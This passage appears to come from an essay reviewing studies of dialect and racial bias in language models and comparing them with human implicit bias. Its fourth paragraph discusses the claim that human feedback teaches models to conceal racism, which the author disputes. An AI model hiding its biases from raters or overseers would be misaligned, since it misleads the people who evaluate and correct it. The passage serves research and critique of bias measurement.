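Oldenhof and colleagues made the closest comparison so far of direct and indirect results. Among 83 Dutch speakers, scores on an Implicit Association Test about the slang correlated at only 0.19 with direct ratings of how strongly they linked the slang with migrants. For seven models, the word test and the direct ratings correlated at 0.58. They suggest that people have separate automatic and deliberate processes, while a model uses the same learned associations for both tasks.

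That may be true, but the first correlation is across people who nearly all knew the slang and its reputation, while the second is across models whose word-test scores ranged from 0.05 (Qwen3-30B) to 0.87 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). A model that knows little about the slang will tend to score low on both tests, which is enough to produce a correlation. The models' answers also changed with their instructions. When told to answer as someone who uses the slang, they rated it more favourably than standard Dutch, so it is hard to say which answers, if any, represent a model's own attitude.

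The most recent models in that study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of 2026 models found almost no bias, but it signaled race through applicants' names. This is the standard method in audits, so developers are more likely to have trained their models to avoid bias based on names than bias based on dialect.

The analogy can also lead readers to assume a motive that the evidence doesn't support. Hofmann and colleagues write that human feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. People conceal prejudice because they fear disapproval or want to think well of themselves. But a model could show the same pattern without concealing anything. If the people judging its answers saw many about Black people and few about speakers of African American English, training would have improved only the first kind.

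Gawronski and colleagues offer a better basis for comparison. They define implicit bias as an effect of group cues on behaviour that the person is unaware of. The invented trials meet the behavioural part of this definition, because a cue to the defendant's group changed the verdict. It is harder to establish whether the model was unaware of the effect. GPT-4 missed most of the bias when Bai and colleagues had it check its own answers, but a model's failure to report an influence may not mean what it would in a person.
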